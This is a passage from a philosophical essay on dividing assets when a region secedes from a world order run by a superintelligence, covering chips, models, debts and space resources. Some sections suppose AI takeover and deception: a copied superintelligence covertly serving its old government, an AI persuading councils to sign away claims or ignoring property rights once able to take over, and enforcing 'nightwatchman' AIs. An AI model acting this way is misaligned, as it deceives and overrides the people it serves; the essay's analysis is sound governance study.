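Under the Yugoslav rule, the leavers would keep every chip in the building. This would give them 1% of the world's compute, twenty times their share of the world's population. The Czechoslovak act could give the same result if the chips count as accessories to the building, though that is an odd classification because the building exists to house them. If they don't count as accessories, the leavers would get a share based on population. The ratio would be 1 to 1,999 rather than 1 to 2, giving them 0.05% of the world's compute.

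The convention divides the chips by what they were used for. The leavers would receive the 3% of the data centre's chips that served the coast, which is 0.03% of the world's compute. If they also received a share of all other chips in proportion to their population, they would have about 0.08% in total. This seems the fairest of the three results. The order put the data centre on this coast because the water was cold, which seems a poor reason to give the region twenty times as much computing power per person as everyone else. But the leavers do need the chips that run their hospitals.

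The Yugoslav rule would also be easy to evade. It divides movable property by where it was on the day a state proclaimed independence. Another successor state that later removes the property without permission must return it or pay full compensation, but an order that shipped the chips out the day before independence would not have to do either under this rule. The convention would be harder to evade, because moving a chip does not change which hospital it used to serve, but the order could reassign the hospitals' work to another data centre a year earlier.

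As a partial remedy, Czechoslovakia's act barred transfers of federal property to either republic for roughly the last three weeks of the federation, except in the ordinary course of business. A freeze on the coast would have to start much earlier, perhaps when the leavers first asked to go, and it would need an inventory. The exception for ordinary business would be risky because data centres replace their chips every few years, and the order could let the old ones wear out and send the new ones elsewhere. It could also leave the chips in place but disable them remotely. The convention requires the old state to prevent damage to property it is handing over, and an exit settlement could extend this duty to software locks.

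The order would still need time to move the work it does for the rest of the world out of the data centre. The Czechoslovak exception for assets that work only as a whole suggests keeping the centre running for both sides for a few years, while the order builds a replacement and the leavers decide how many chips they need.

### Satellites

Satellites have no location on Earth and most of them serve everyone, so the leavers would have a claim to an equitable proportion. If the order has 20,000 satellites, the leavers' share by population is ten. Ten satellites in low orbits would be little use to a small country, because each would pass over the coast for only a few minutes at a time.

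Yugoslavia's embassies raised a similar difficulty, because a state could not use a fraction of a building. The five states instead shared out whole embassies by value and region, and each began by choosing one property. Bosnia, for example, chose the embassy in London. This worked because an embassy is useful by itself. For satellites, the leavers would do better with a guaranteed right to use the whole network for navigation, weather forecasts and calls. They would then depend on the order to keep the service running, so they might have good reason to put a few simple weather satellites of their own in higher orbits.

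### A model that both sides can have

Dividing an AI model by population makes no sense, because a group with 0.05% of the population could not use 0.05% of a model. The order can give the departing group a copy, so the closest precedents are the rules on archives, which can also be copied.

The convention gives a new state the records it needs for the normal administration of its territory. Each side must also supply copies of other records that concern the opposite side's territory, usually at the requesting side's expense. The Yugoslav agreement includes computerised records and lets some archives become a common heritage, which every successor state may consult and copy. It divides federal patents and copyrights in roughly the same proportions as financial assets. Czechoslovakia transferred technical documentation and know-how along with the property they belonged to.

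These rules suggest that whoever gets the coast's water system should also get the model that runs it, with its manuals and the data it needs. Without the model, the leavers would have pumps that nobody there knew how to operate. They could make a similar claim to the models that read medical scans or manage the grid. Shares are usually limited because whatever one side gets, the other loses, but both sides can have a copy of a model.

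The order could still lose sales if it charges other users for the model and the leavers start offering the same service. A licence could prevent this by letting the leavers use the model at home but not sell access to it. A more serious objection is that a powerful model could help someone design a weapon. The Yugoslav agreement left military property to separate negotiations, and the order could reasonably do the same with any sufficiently dangerous model. But it should have to show the danger in each case, because otherwise it could withhold even the water model by classifying it as a weapon.

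Archives are a poor precedent for the superintelligence itself because a copy of it, unlike a copy of a land register, could go on pursuing the aims it had before. If it had been loyal to the order, the copy might keep serving the old government from inside the new state's ministries, and the leavers probably couldn't check whether it did. Those who object to being ruled by an AI wouldn't want the copy anyway. If the superintelligence is a person, perhaps neither side has the right to copy it without its consent.

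For most purposes, the leavers would be better off with several narrow models that their own engineers could test and switch off than with a copy of the superintelligence. They would also need chips to run any model. The order could give them every model it had without losing much, but this would do them little good if they had no chips.

Some leavers may care more about the data the order keeps. It could hold detailed models of each of them, built from thirty years of medical records and conversations, and use these to predict how they will vote or negotiate. Under the convention, the old state's rights to archives end when they pass to the new state, but it can ask for copies of records connected with its own territory. The leavers would need a separate promise to delete personal data. Deletion would be hard to verify, because a secret copy takes up little space and making one leaves the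 original intact.

### The order's debts

The convention's definition of state debt would cover little of what a worldwide government owed. It includes only debts to other states, international organizations and other subjects of international law, and a government of the whole world would have no other states to borrow from. Its creditors would be its own people, who might hold its bonds or expect pensions.

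The Yugoslav agreement is more useful on pensions. Each successor state pays the pensions it funded when it was a republic, and generally the pensions of its own citizens who had worked for the federation. The leavers could likewise pay the pensions of the coast's retired harbour inspectors, ideally with part of any pension fund the order had built up for them.

Suppose the order also owes bondholders $4,000 trillion. The leavers' share would be $2 trillion if the debt were divided by population, $6 trillion if by product, and $40 trillion if by compute. Article 40 suggests adjusting these figures for particular assets. If the order borrowed $3 trillion to buy the data centre's chips and then removed them, the leavers shouldn't have to repay that loan.

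Even the smallest figure, $400,000 each, would ruin leavers who gave up AI and each produced $20,000 a year. But they would also leave behind nearly everything the loans had paid for. South Sudan's case suggests a simple exchange, in which the order keeps the debts and the leavers give up their share of assets outside the coast. The convention's rule for former colonies also supports this, because under it even an agreement to share debts must not endanger the new state's "fundamental economic equilibria".

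### Rich regions that want to leave

The law of succession offers little guidance on whether a region ought to keep what it receives. In *Secession*, Buchanan worries that a rich region may leave to avoid helping poorer ones. He also accepts that secession can be justified when a state exploits one region to benefit others without a good moral reason, which he calls discriminatory redistribution. A movement might claim to be a victim of discriminatory redistribution when it is leaving to avoid helping poorer regions.

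The coast produces $6 million per person each year, three times the world average of $2 million. If the order shares income equally, about $20 trillion of the coast's $30 trillion goes to people elsewhere each year. If the coast left, each person who remained would lose about $2,000 a year, or 0.1% of their income, so nobody would become poor.

The loss would be much greater if many rich regions left. Suppose regions with a tenth of the world's people and 60% of its product took their income with them. Average income for everyone else would fall from $2 million to about $890,000. They would still be wealthy by present standards, so someone who thinks justice requires only that everyone have enough might not object, but an egalitarian would object because people in the regions that left would have more than thirteen times as much as those who stayed.

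The leavers can't consistently claim the $30 trillion and also argue that the region isn't rich because it would produce only $20,000 a person without the superintelligence. If they want to keep the income, they have to accept that the region is rich and explain why they should stop sharing that income. Similarly, if the order takes back the chips, it can't also complain that the leavers are taking their wealth with them.

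The order could test whether a region is leaving for the money by offering to let it go on condition that it keeps paying $20 trillion a year for as long as it earns $30 trillion. People who object to AI rule should find this tolerable, particularly if they mean to switch the data centre off, which would end the payments. If the movement lost interest after hearing the offer, it was probably motivated by money.

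Yugoslavia's richer republics had paid into a federal fund for the poorer ones and Kosovo. The 2001 agreement cancelled all claims on the fund, so contributors got no refund but didn't have to pay their arrears, and borrowers didn't have to repay their loans. This is a sensible way to treat past redistribution. If the order had taxed the coast fairly for thirty years, those who leave should not get that money back. Whether they should keep paying depends on whether people owe fair shares to everyone or only to those who live under the same institutions.

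### Repaying what the order built

Even if Maguire is right that a nation can secede without wrongfully taking territory, the order may have a claim to the value of what it built on the land. The superintelligence may have installed solar panels and chips in a region using resources that people on other continents would otherwise have had. If the region leaves a year later and keeps everything, those people will have given up resources for infrastructure that belongs to another country.

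It would be wrong to charge the leavers what the solar field and data centre originally cost. Suppose the two cost $60 trillion and the coast has sent $20 trillion a year to the rest of the world since they opened. The order would have recovered its money in three years, or during the fourth if it is also owed a 5% return. After ten years, it could hardly claim to have lost money on them. It might still lose future income, but since it has recovered its costs, it would need another argument for claiming that income, such as the egalitarian one about rich regions.

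The leavers may say that they never asked for these benefits. Nozick argues that people can't create a debt by giving someone a benefit and then demanding payment. In his example, neighbours set up a public address system and take turns entertaining everyone. One man has enjoyed listening from his window, but Nozick denies that he must give up a day to run the system when his turn comes, since he never agreed to take part.

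This reply is strong when people could not refuse a benefit or can't give it back. The superintelligence may have drained the pasture, and its hospitals may have kept every child on the coast healthy. The leavers can't return a healthy childhood, and most never had a chance to decline it. The convention's rule that former colonies take on no debts may rest on similar reasoning, since a colony does not choose what its rulers build. The coast's position is close to a colony's if the order absorbed it against its will.

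The reply is weaker for things the leavers could still hand back. If a stranger builds a garage on a man's land while he is away, the man does not have to pay for it. But if the stranger offers to remove it and restore the ground, and the man insists on keeping it, he is choosing to have a garage. The leavers would have the same choice about the panels and the chips when they left.

A fair price would then be what the order could recover by removing the panels. If the used panels would be worth $1 trillion elsewhere and taking them down would cost $300 billion, the leavers could keep them for $700 billion. They would pay nothing for the levelled ground or the foundations, because the order couldn't take those. Even $700 billion might be too much if the order had already recovered its costs several times over. The leavers could also ask to deduct any rent the order hadn't paid for the site.

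Some leavers asked for the investment. If the region's council competed with other coastal regions for the data centre and promised to host it for forty years, leaving after five would break an agreement. The promise would not bind people who were never allowed to vote, but it should carry some weight if the council was elected and the terms were clear. However, a superintelligence might have been able to persuade almost any council to sign, which is a reason to give less weight to promises that only one side understood.

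### Leaving as a threat

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 1991 that a constitution should not include a right to secede. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he draws on the economist Albert O. Hirschman. A minority that can always leave may stop trying to persuade others and instead threaten to secede whenever it loses a vote, so that the threat works as a veto even if nobody ever secedes.

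How much the coast could gain by threatening to leave depends on how the two sides would divide the assets. If the leavers could take the field, the chips and a copy of the superintelligence, they might still earn $30 trillion a year on their own. Equal sharing inside the order leaves them with $10 trillion, so they could demand up to $20 trillion more to stay. Every other rich region could make the same demand, and the sharing would soon end. If the order kept the chips and the superintelligence, and the leavers could expect only the $0.2 trillion estimated earlier for an easily replaced site, they would lose money by leaving, so a threat to leave for financial gain would not be credible.

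Stricter terms would therefore discourage threats made for money without stopping people who care more about self-government than income. But if the terms were so strict that leaving meant losing the hospitals' chips and the water model, even people who hated the order would have to stay. The leavers should at least get what they need to sustain themselves independently, and nobody could extort much from the order by threatening to leave with only that.

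Sunstein's objection also assumes a democracy in which people can persuade each other. If the superintelligence makes every decision and listens to nobody, a threat to leave has no such debate to spoil and may be the only influence people have. The objection is stronger where human assemblies set the aims. A superintelligence would probably be good at telling whether a region really meant to leave, so bluffing would rarely work. But it could respond to a sincere threat only by making staying more attractive.

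The order can make threats too, because the group that ends up outside doesn't always start the separation. Malaysia, for example, expelled Singapore from its federation. A superintelligence could threaten to expel a region and keep the region's chips unless the region stopped complaining. A rule against expulsion would protect the region, and so would a guaranteed minimum of assets for anyone who leaves.

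Buchanan replies to Sunstein that a constitution can allow secession but make it slow and difficult, as the US constitution does with amendments. Ethiopia's constitution requires two supermajorities and a waiting period. Hurdles like these would filter out threats made in anger. But a three-year waiting period would also give the order time to move the chips, so it would need to come with an asset freeze.

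The encyclopedia also mentions that promising an exit at the start may make people more willing to join a new union, because they can leave if it goes badly. If the coast accepted the superintelligence's rule on those terms, the order built the solar field knowing that the region might leave. The order could have protected itself by agreeing on a price in advance. If it didn't, its later demand for compensation would be weaker.

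The best time to agree on these terms would be before anyone wants to leave and before the order has decided where to build. A region that didn't yet know whether it would host a data centre would have reason to accept a rule that was fair to both hosts and customers. The superintelligence might already know which regions would be hosts, since it would choose the sites.

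## Claims to resources in space

People can argue over a solar field or a satellite by asking who built it and who paid for it, but those questions don't apply to a star that no probe has visited. Much more is also at stake in space. Earth catches less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so if the order surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the leavers' share by population (0.05%) would be about a million times all the sunlight that falls on Earth. The online essay *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that Earth's whole economy could not compete with whoever owned such a swarm of collectors. Leavers who took the coast but claimed nothing beyond Earth would give up nearly all the energy in dispute.

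### Stars that no one has reached

None of the four theories of territory gives anyone a claim to an unvisited star, because nobody has used it, established justice there, shaped it over generations or made a home there.

Miller's argument is about places where a nation has lived, so it doesn't readily extend to the North Star, even if the port's fishermen have steered by it for six centuries and put it in their songs. The leavers might cite the star's symbolic value to claim it, but sailors from every northern country have steered by it too.

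The order could make a slightly better argument from Simmons's view that actively pursuing a thing can strengthen a claim to it, since sending a probe to a star is a way of pursuing that star. This might support a claim to the probe's landing site, but hardly to the other 100 billion stars in the same galaxy.

The theories would start to apply once people lived there. After a few generations, a colony would have homes, laws and graves, and its people could claim the place against an owner on Earth who had never seen it. Leavers who held only legal title to a galaxy might lose it, with some justice, to settlers who had lived there for a thousand years.

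A claim to resources in space could rest on equal shares, agreement or first arrival. First arrival resembles Locke's rule for unowned land, but the Lockean proviso limits it to claims that leave enough and as good for others. Taking one galaxy out of billions would meet that condition, but an order whose probes reached every galaxy first would leave nothing. Groups that had left the order could not win a race against it, especially if they had given up AI.

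A race to claim resources in space might also destroy some of them. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an article by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns that competitors might burn the resources of whole stars to push more probes closer to the speed of light. Forethought is unsure how much competitors could waste this way.

80,000 Hours' *Space governance* suggests deciding in advance how to allocate property in space, while Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space governance to keep options open. Delay would suit groups that leave only if nobody could seize resources in the meantime, because otherwise the order could launch probes to claim them first.

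### What space law says

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 states have joined, a state can't gain ownership of a planet or any other part of space by arriving first or building a base there. Article I calls the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind" and gives every state free access. Article II forbids states to appropriate any part of space by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means".

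The Moon Agreement of 1979 calls the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind. Its parties promise to set up a system for sharing the benefits of mining equitably once mining becomes feasible. Fewer than twenty states are parties, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. The agreement covers only the solar system, so it would not apply to any other star.

A United States law of 2015 lets American citizens own and sell what they extract from an asteroid, but disclaims any sovereignty over the asteroid itself. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed laws that also allow ownership of extracted resources. The Artemis Accords are non-binding principles that the United States launched in 2020 and more than fifty countries have signed. They state that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. Supporters compare extraction to fishing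 on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the water.

The comparison works for a company that takes a few tonnes of metal from an asteroid. But a superintelligence could take the whole asteroid, and perhaps eventually a whole star, without claiming the place where it was, so the ban on appropriation protects very little if extraction has no upper limit.

The Outer Space Treaty would give groups that leave the order access to space but no definite share of it. Article I says that the use of space should benefit all countries, but it doesn't say by how much, and a country without rockets can make little use of a right of access. It is also unclear whether the treaty would still bind anyone, because it is an agreement between states and a worldwide order might have replaced all of them.

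A plan to hand out galaxies as private property would probably need a new treaty. The Outer Space Treaty bars states from claiming stars and makes them responsible for what their citizens do in space, so a state could hardly give a star to a citizen.

### How many galaxies is 0.05%?

The online essay *If stars were given out today* uses an estimate from the philosopher Toby Ord's paper *The Edges of Our Universe* that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. An equal share for the 5 million leavers would be 0.05% of these, or 10 million galaxies. Each person would get two galaxies, or about 200 billion stars. The count of 4 billion galaxies mentioned earlier would reduce the leavers' total to 2 million, while kh's figure of roughly 10 per person would raise it to 50 million.

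The basis for the division matters even more than the count:

| Basis for the share | Share | Galaxies | Galaxies per leaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.05% | 10 million | 2 |
| Product before leaving | 0.15% | 30 million | 6 |
| Compute before leaving | 1% | 200 million | 40 |
| Product after giving up AI | about 0.0005% | 100,000 | 0.02 |

Only the population figure reflects an equal claim to natural resources. If the order sold galaxies to the highest bidder after the leavers had gone back to producing $20,000 each a year, the leavers might get about a hundredth of an equal share (last row).

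Giving each group the same number of galaxies could still be unfair, because distance affects what an owner can do with them. The universe is expanding, so a probe could reach many of the farthest galaxies but never send anything back. Someone who stayed on Earth would get nothing from those galaxies except the knowledge of owning them. One remedy would be to give each group a cone of space that widens outward from Earth, so that every group received near and far galaxies in about the same proportions.

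The expansion of space also puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe out of reach each year. At that rate, the leavers would lose one of their 10 million galaxies about every 500 years, so both sides could negotiate for a long time and lose little.

### The tradable claims in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, contains one of the few plans for making such an allocation. It presents its recommendation as a story in which the United States and China jointly slow AI development, delaying superintelligence until 2040. The government that follows is close to a superintelligence-governed order. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, AIs take over the "sovereignty layer" of government, which includes control of nuclear weapons, while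 humans go on making everyday policy.

The material on space is in an epilogue and a supplement. Alexander says the group moved it out of the main text because they worried that descriptions of galaxy auctions would put off Washington policymakers.

Readers of the supplement to *AI 2040* describe a broad distribution of claims to space resources, which people can sell. One commenter says in a discussion of the plan that each person would receive, in expectation, a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. According to a critic of the plan, the supplement considers a waiting period before anyone may sell, though it calls even this somewhat paternalistic. It also considers releasing the resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. One of the plan's authors says in the same discussion that people should in practice mostly leave such questions to the AIs, and that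 the group wanted to sketch a possible concrete answer.

Under the staged version, the leavers would get about a million galaxies at the start and another million a century later. By then they would have been gone for generations, and the remaining order might claim that the later stages were meant for its own members. To prevent this, the exit settlement would need to name the leavers as recipients in every stage.

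It would also need to specify whether owning a galaxy includes jurisdiction over it. In the plan, rules against slavery and torture apply everywhere, regardless of ownership. Groups that leave might accept both rules but still want to know who could add others.

### Making present inequality permanent

The critic who described the supplement objects that people with money today would buy other people's galaxies and stay ahead forever. *If stars were given out today* describes an extreme case in which the stars are divided by present wealth. With about $450 trillion of world wealth and 2 × 10²¹ stars, each dollar would entitle its owner to about 4.4 million stars. A person with $22,500 would get a galaxy the size of the Milky Way, and a person with no wealth would get nothing.

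The plan starts with claims spread widely, so who ends up holding them depends on who sells. A critic compares it to Russia after the Soviet Union, where ordinary people received vouchers for shares in state companies and many sold them cheaply. Within a decade, a small group controlled the companies.

A commenter on *AI 2040* doubts that this would happen with galaxies, because there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. The coastal example supports this doubt. If average income is $2 million a year, offering everyone one year's income for their claims would cost $20,000 trillion, the world's entire output for a year. But sales could continue for centuries, and a few buyers could end up with thousands of times the normal share even if most people never sold.

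The critic thinks this matters because someone with more energy could live longer. A thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so their owner might live, or run a digital mind, about a thousand times as long. The critic accepts that someone with one galaxy would still live for an extremely long time. The argument is weaker for leavers who want an ordinary human lifespan, since one star like the Sun could support their whole community for billions of years. They would probably worry more that owners of a thousand galaxies could coerce them.

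One of the critic's two alternatives is to make shares inalienable, so that nobody could sell them, pledge them for a loan or lease them for a thousand years. Most countries already have a similar rule against people selling their organs. Making shares inalienable would prevent some trades that both sides wanted, but it would protect leavers from having to give up their share in exchange for being allowed to leave.

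The other alternative is to leave most resources unallocated. The critic suggests giving out everything within 1,000 light-years now and assigning each further shell of 1,000 light-years later, through some competition or civic process. The first round would cover only a small part of the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light-years across. It might contain 10 million stars, and an equal share for the leavers would be 5,000 of them. A comment on *A nightwatchman on every probe* similarly proposes increasing each person's resources tenfold at a time and looking at the results before the next increase.

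Later rounds would let people correct mistakes, but they could hurt the leavers. People who had given up AI would lose almost any competition against people who hadn't, and after leaving they would have no vote in the order's civic processes. They would do better with inalienable shares, or with a guaranteed portion of every round.

### Would a claim to a galaxy survive?

*On owning galaxies*, another online essay, dismisses the whole discussion of who will own what. It argues that property rights are only "entries in government databases" and last only while someone with enough power enforces them. The Aztecs had gold and the Spanish had better weapons, so the Spanish took the gold. A superintelligence would be more powerful than any government and, according to the essay, would have no reason to hand the universe to humans when it could keep it. Even an AI that respected contracts could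 get people to sign everything away.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Dos Capital*, shares this view. He compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

Alexander replies to the essay that he considers the survival of property one possibility among many. He thinks a future AI might follow a document written by its company to set out how it should behave, and that this document would tell it to obey the law. Secretly rewriting the document to serve one person would require the cooperation of many employees, some of whom would probably object. New institutions could then grow out of the old ones, and money might keep its value. The essay's author answers that companies wrote these documents for chatbots, and that training an AI on such a document doesn't make the AI want to follow it once it could take over.

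Another commenter thinks there is a more than 90% chance that a superintelligence would ignore property rights. In the remaining cases, a small group that controlled the AI might divide space into something like plots, and each member could do almost anything on their own plot. The plots would be a kind of property, but the people of a fishing port would probably not belong to the group.

LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) defends keeping liberal institutions through periods of radical change. It points out that Marx expected industrial capitalism to end in crisis, but wages rose and political power spread under property rights, free contract and democracy. This history is encouraging, but factory owners needed workers, who could strike, whereas a superintelligence that could do all the work itself would not need the groups that left.

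The essay's objection is mainly about people who expect their shares in AI companies to become galaxies. The essay argues that even an AI that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived. The objection is weaker against claims to an equal share, which don't depend on that distribution, and a benevolent superintelligence might well respect them. The order in this case has also let the leavers go when it could have stopped them, which is some evidence that it respects people's claims.

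A group that leaves the order could use a galaxy millions of light-years away only if the order honored the group's claim for millions of years, and the group could do nothing if the order stopped honoring it. A smaller share that the group could use soon, such as power from collectors around the Sun, would be safer than a title to distant galaxies.

### An enforcing AI on every probe

Forethought's article proposes a way to make such promises hold. On Earth, a government can punish a crime after it happens, but news of an attack on a colony in the Andromeda galaxy would take about 2.5 million years to reach Earth, even at the speed of light. A footnote cites an observation that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months to arrive. A message to even the nearest star beyond the Sun would take more than four years.

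Forethought wants every probe that leaves the solar system to carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligence that enforces a short universal code at the probe's destination. The idea comes from a passing suggestion in the supplement to *AI 2040*, and the name comes from Nozick's term for a state that does little more than protect people and enforce contracts.

The nightwatchman would stop colonists from seizing other people's resources, creating suffering on an astronomical scale or doing anything that might destroy the universe. Some physical theories allow for a bubble of destruction that would spread at the speed of light, though nobody knows whether anyone could start one. To do this job, the nightwatchman would have to stay more powerful than everyone else in the colony. It would monitor heavy industry and new AIs, audit how people used computing power, and let no probe leave without a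 copy of the nightwatchman aboard. It might also enforce contracts between distant colonies and collect taxes for public goods.

Forethought acknowledges that a bad code could last forever and that a flaw shared by all the nightwatchmen would endanger every colony at once. Using several designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one design was faulty. The surveillance would also be incompatible with some people's ideas of freedom. Forethought says it would probably oppose its proposal if nobody could guarantee that a nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. With that guarantee, it thinks colonists should not be allowed to "entirely self-govern".

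Whether leavers under a nightwatchman have really left the order depends mostly on who can change its code. If the two sides agree on three prohibitions when the leavers exit and neither can add a fourth alone, the nightwatchman is like an inspector under an arms treaty, and a country that admits nuclear inspectors is still independent. Unlike a country that can expel its inspectors, however, the leavers could not expel a nightwatchman.

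Under Forethought's sketch, if a vote of everyone added a prohibition, the nightwatchmen in every star system would start enforcing it. The leavers would still have 0.05% of the votes, and they might also have to pay taxes. That would make them something like a self-governing province, free of most of the order's laws but still subject to its authority to make new ones. Requiring their consent to any change would fix this, perhaps with an exception for bans on newly discovered ways to destroy everything.

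People who object to being ruled by an AI may not be satisfied even then, because Nozick's nightwatchman is still a state, although a minimal one, and this version would be a superintelligence with permanent power over them. According to a footnote in Forethought's article, very slow probes and probes that carry no self-replicating technology pose no threat and so wouldn't need a nightwatchman. A community without AI could therefore leave on a slow ship without one. At 1% of the speed of light, the ship would reach the nearest star in about 420 years and Andromeda in about 250 million. The community might only partly avoid AI rule this way, since a faster probe with a nightwatchman could reach its destination first.

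The people of the coast are in an easier position because they want to stay on Earth, and the rule covers only probes that leave the solar system. They could own galaxies they never visited and depend on the order's machines, the nightwatchmen, to protect those galaxies, as an investor depends on foreign courts to protect property abroad. On Earth, they could live under their own law without having to obey those machines.

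### A share for an oppressive regime

If every group received an equal share, groups that treat their members badly would receive one too. One critic of *AI 2040* worries that a deal with China could give an autocracy a share of the universe proportional to its population, and power over as many as 10⁵² future people. A commenter on *AI 2040* is also unconvinced that handing large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics is a good idea.

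Another commenter replies that the plan forbids slavery and torture and might add a right to exit. He thinks the main alternative to leaving each other alone is a war over whose values will fill the universe, and that dogmatic settlers would probably change within a few hundred or a few thousand years. The counterargument is that a believer could tell an AI to keep him faithful forever, and others might copy him to prove their devotion. Past dogmas faded partly because nobody had a reliable way to make a community keep them.

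The same worry applies to the people who leave. kh would let the inhabitants of an AI-free galaxy turn fascist, and a group might want to leave a superintelligence's rule because the superintelligence stops its members from beating children. Even if the adults consented to life in the group, their children did not.

Giving shares to individuals instead of governments would help a little, but a dictator could still force his subjects to sign their shares over to him, so the shares would also have to be inalienable. People who have a right to exit also need somewhere to go, and for those inside a sealed galaxy the nearest alternative might be millions of years away. A settlement could reserve some stars within each galaxy for those who later want to leave the group that owns it. Reserving one in a thousand of a typical galaxy's 100 billion stars would leave the owners with almost all of them.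 Somebody, probably a nightwatchman, would have to keep the route to the reserved stars open.

The best argument for making even the most independent leavers accept some enforcement is that they are asking the order to recognize a right to leave, and they can hardly deny their own children the same right.

### Giving up a share, or trading it for land

Whether the leavers forfeit their share depends on why they had one. They would keep an equal share of the kind Steiner defends, but lose a benefit reserved for the order's members. To treat galaxies as such a benefit, the order would have to explain how it came to own them, and none of the theories of territory can justify that ownership. If galaxies belong to whoever reaches them first, the leavers have nothing to forfeit except the chance to compete for them.

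The order could require groups that leave to sign away their share of space resources as a condition of exit. They should probably be able to refuse, because an order that controls every way out could demand almost anything. The waiver would also bind descendants who had no part in the decision, and the great-grandchildren of a group that rejects AI today may want to travel to the stars.

Leavers who plan to stay on Earth may prefer to trade their share of space for land. They would give up galaxies that are useless to them for a place to live, and the order would gain resources it can use. The critic's proposal to make shares inalienable would prohibit this trade. That seems a real drawback, and an exception for land that a group needs to govern itself would be reasonable.

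The people of the coast should be careful about accepting such a trade. If Miller or Stilz is right that they already have a claim to the coast, they would be giving up 10 million galaxies for something they are owed. They might sensibly trade for extras, such as the unused moor or the chips that run their hospitals.

The order also could not sell them land where other people live, because those people's occupancy rights aren't the order's to trade. An uninhabited island would avoid this problem, as long as the order had good title to it or nobody else had a better one.

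A landless group has the most to gain from trading galaxies for land. The 100,000 people scattered across many cities, who have no homeland to claim, would be entitled to 200,000 galaxies and could offer most of them for an island and jurisdiction over it. A fair trade would be hard to judge, because the order controls all the land and would understand the value of a galaxy far better than they did. They could protect themselves by keeping part of their share. If they kept one galaxy in a hundred, they would still have 2,000, or one for every fifty members.
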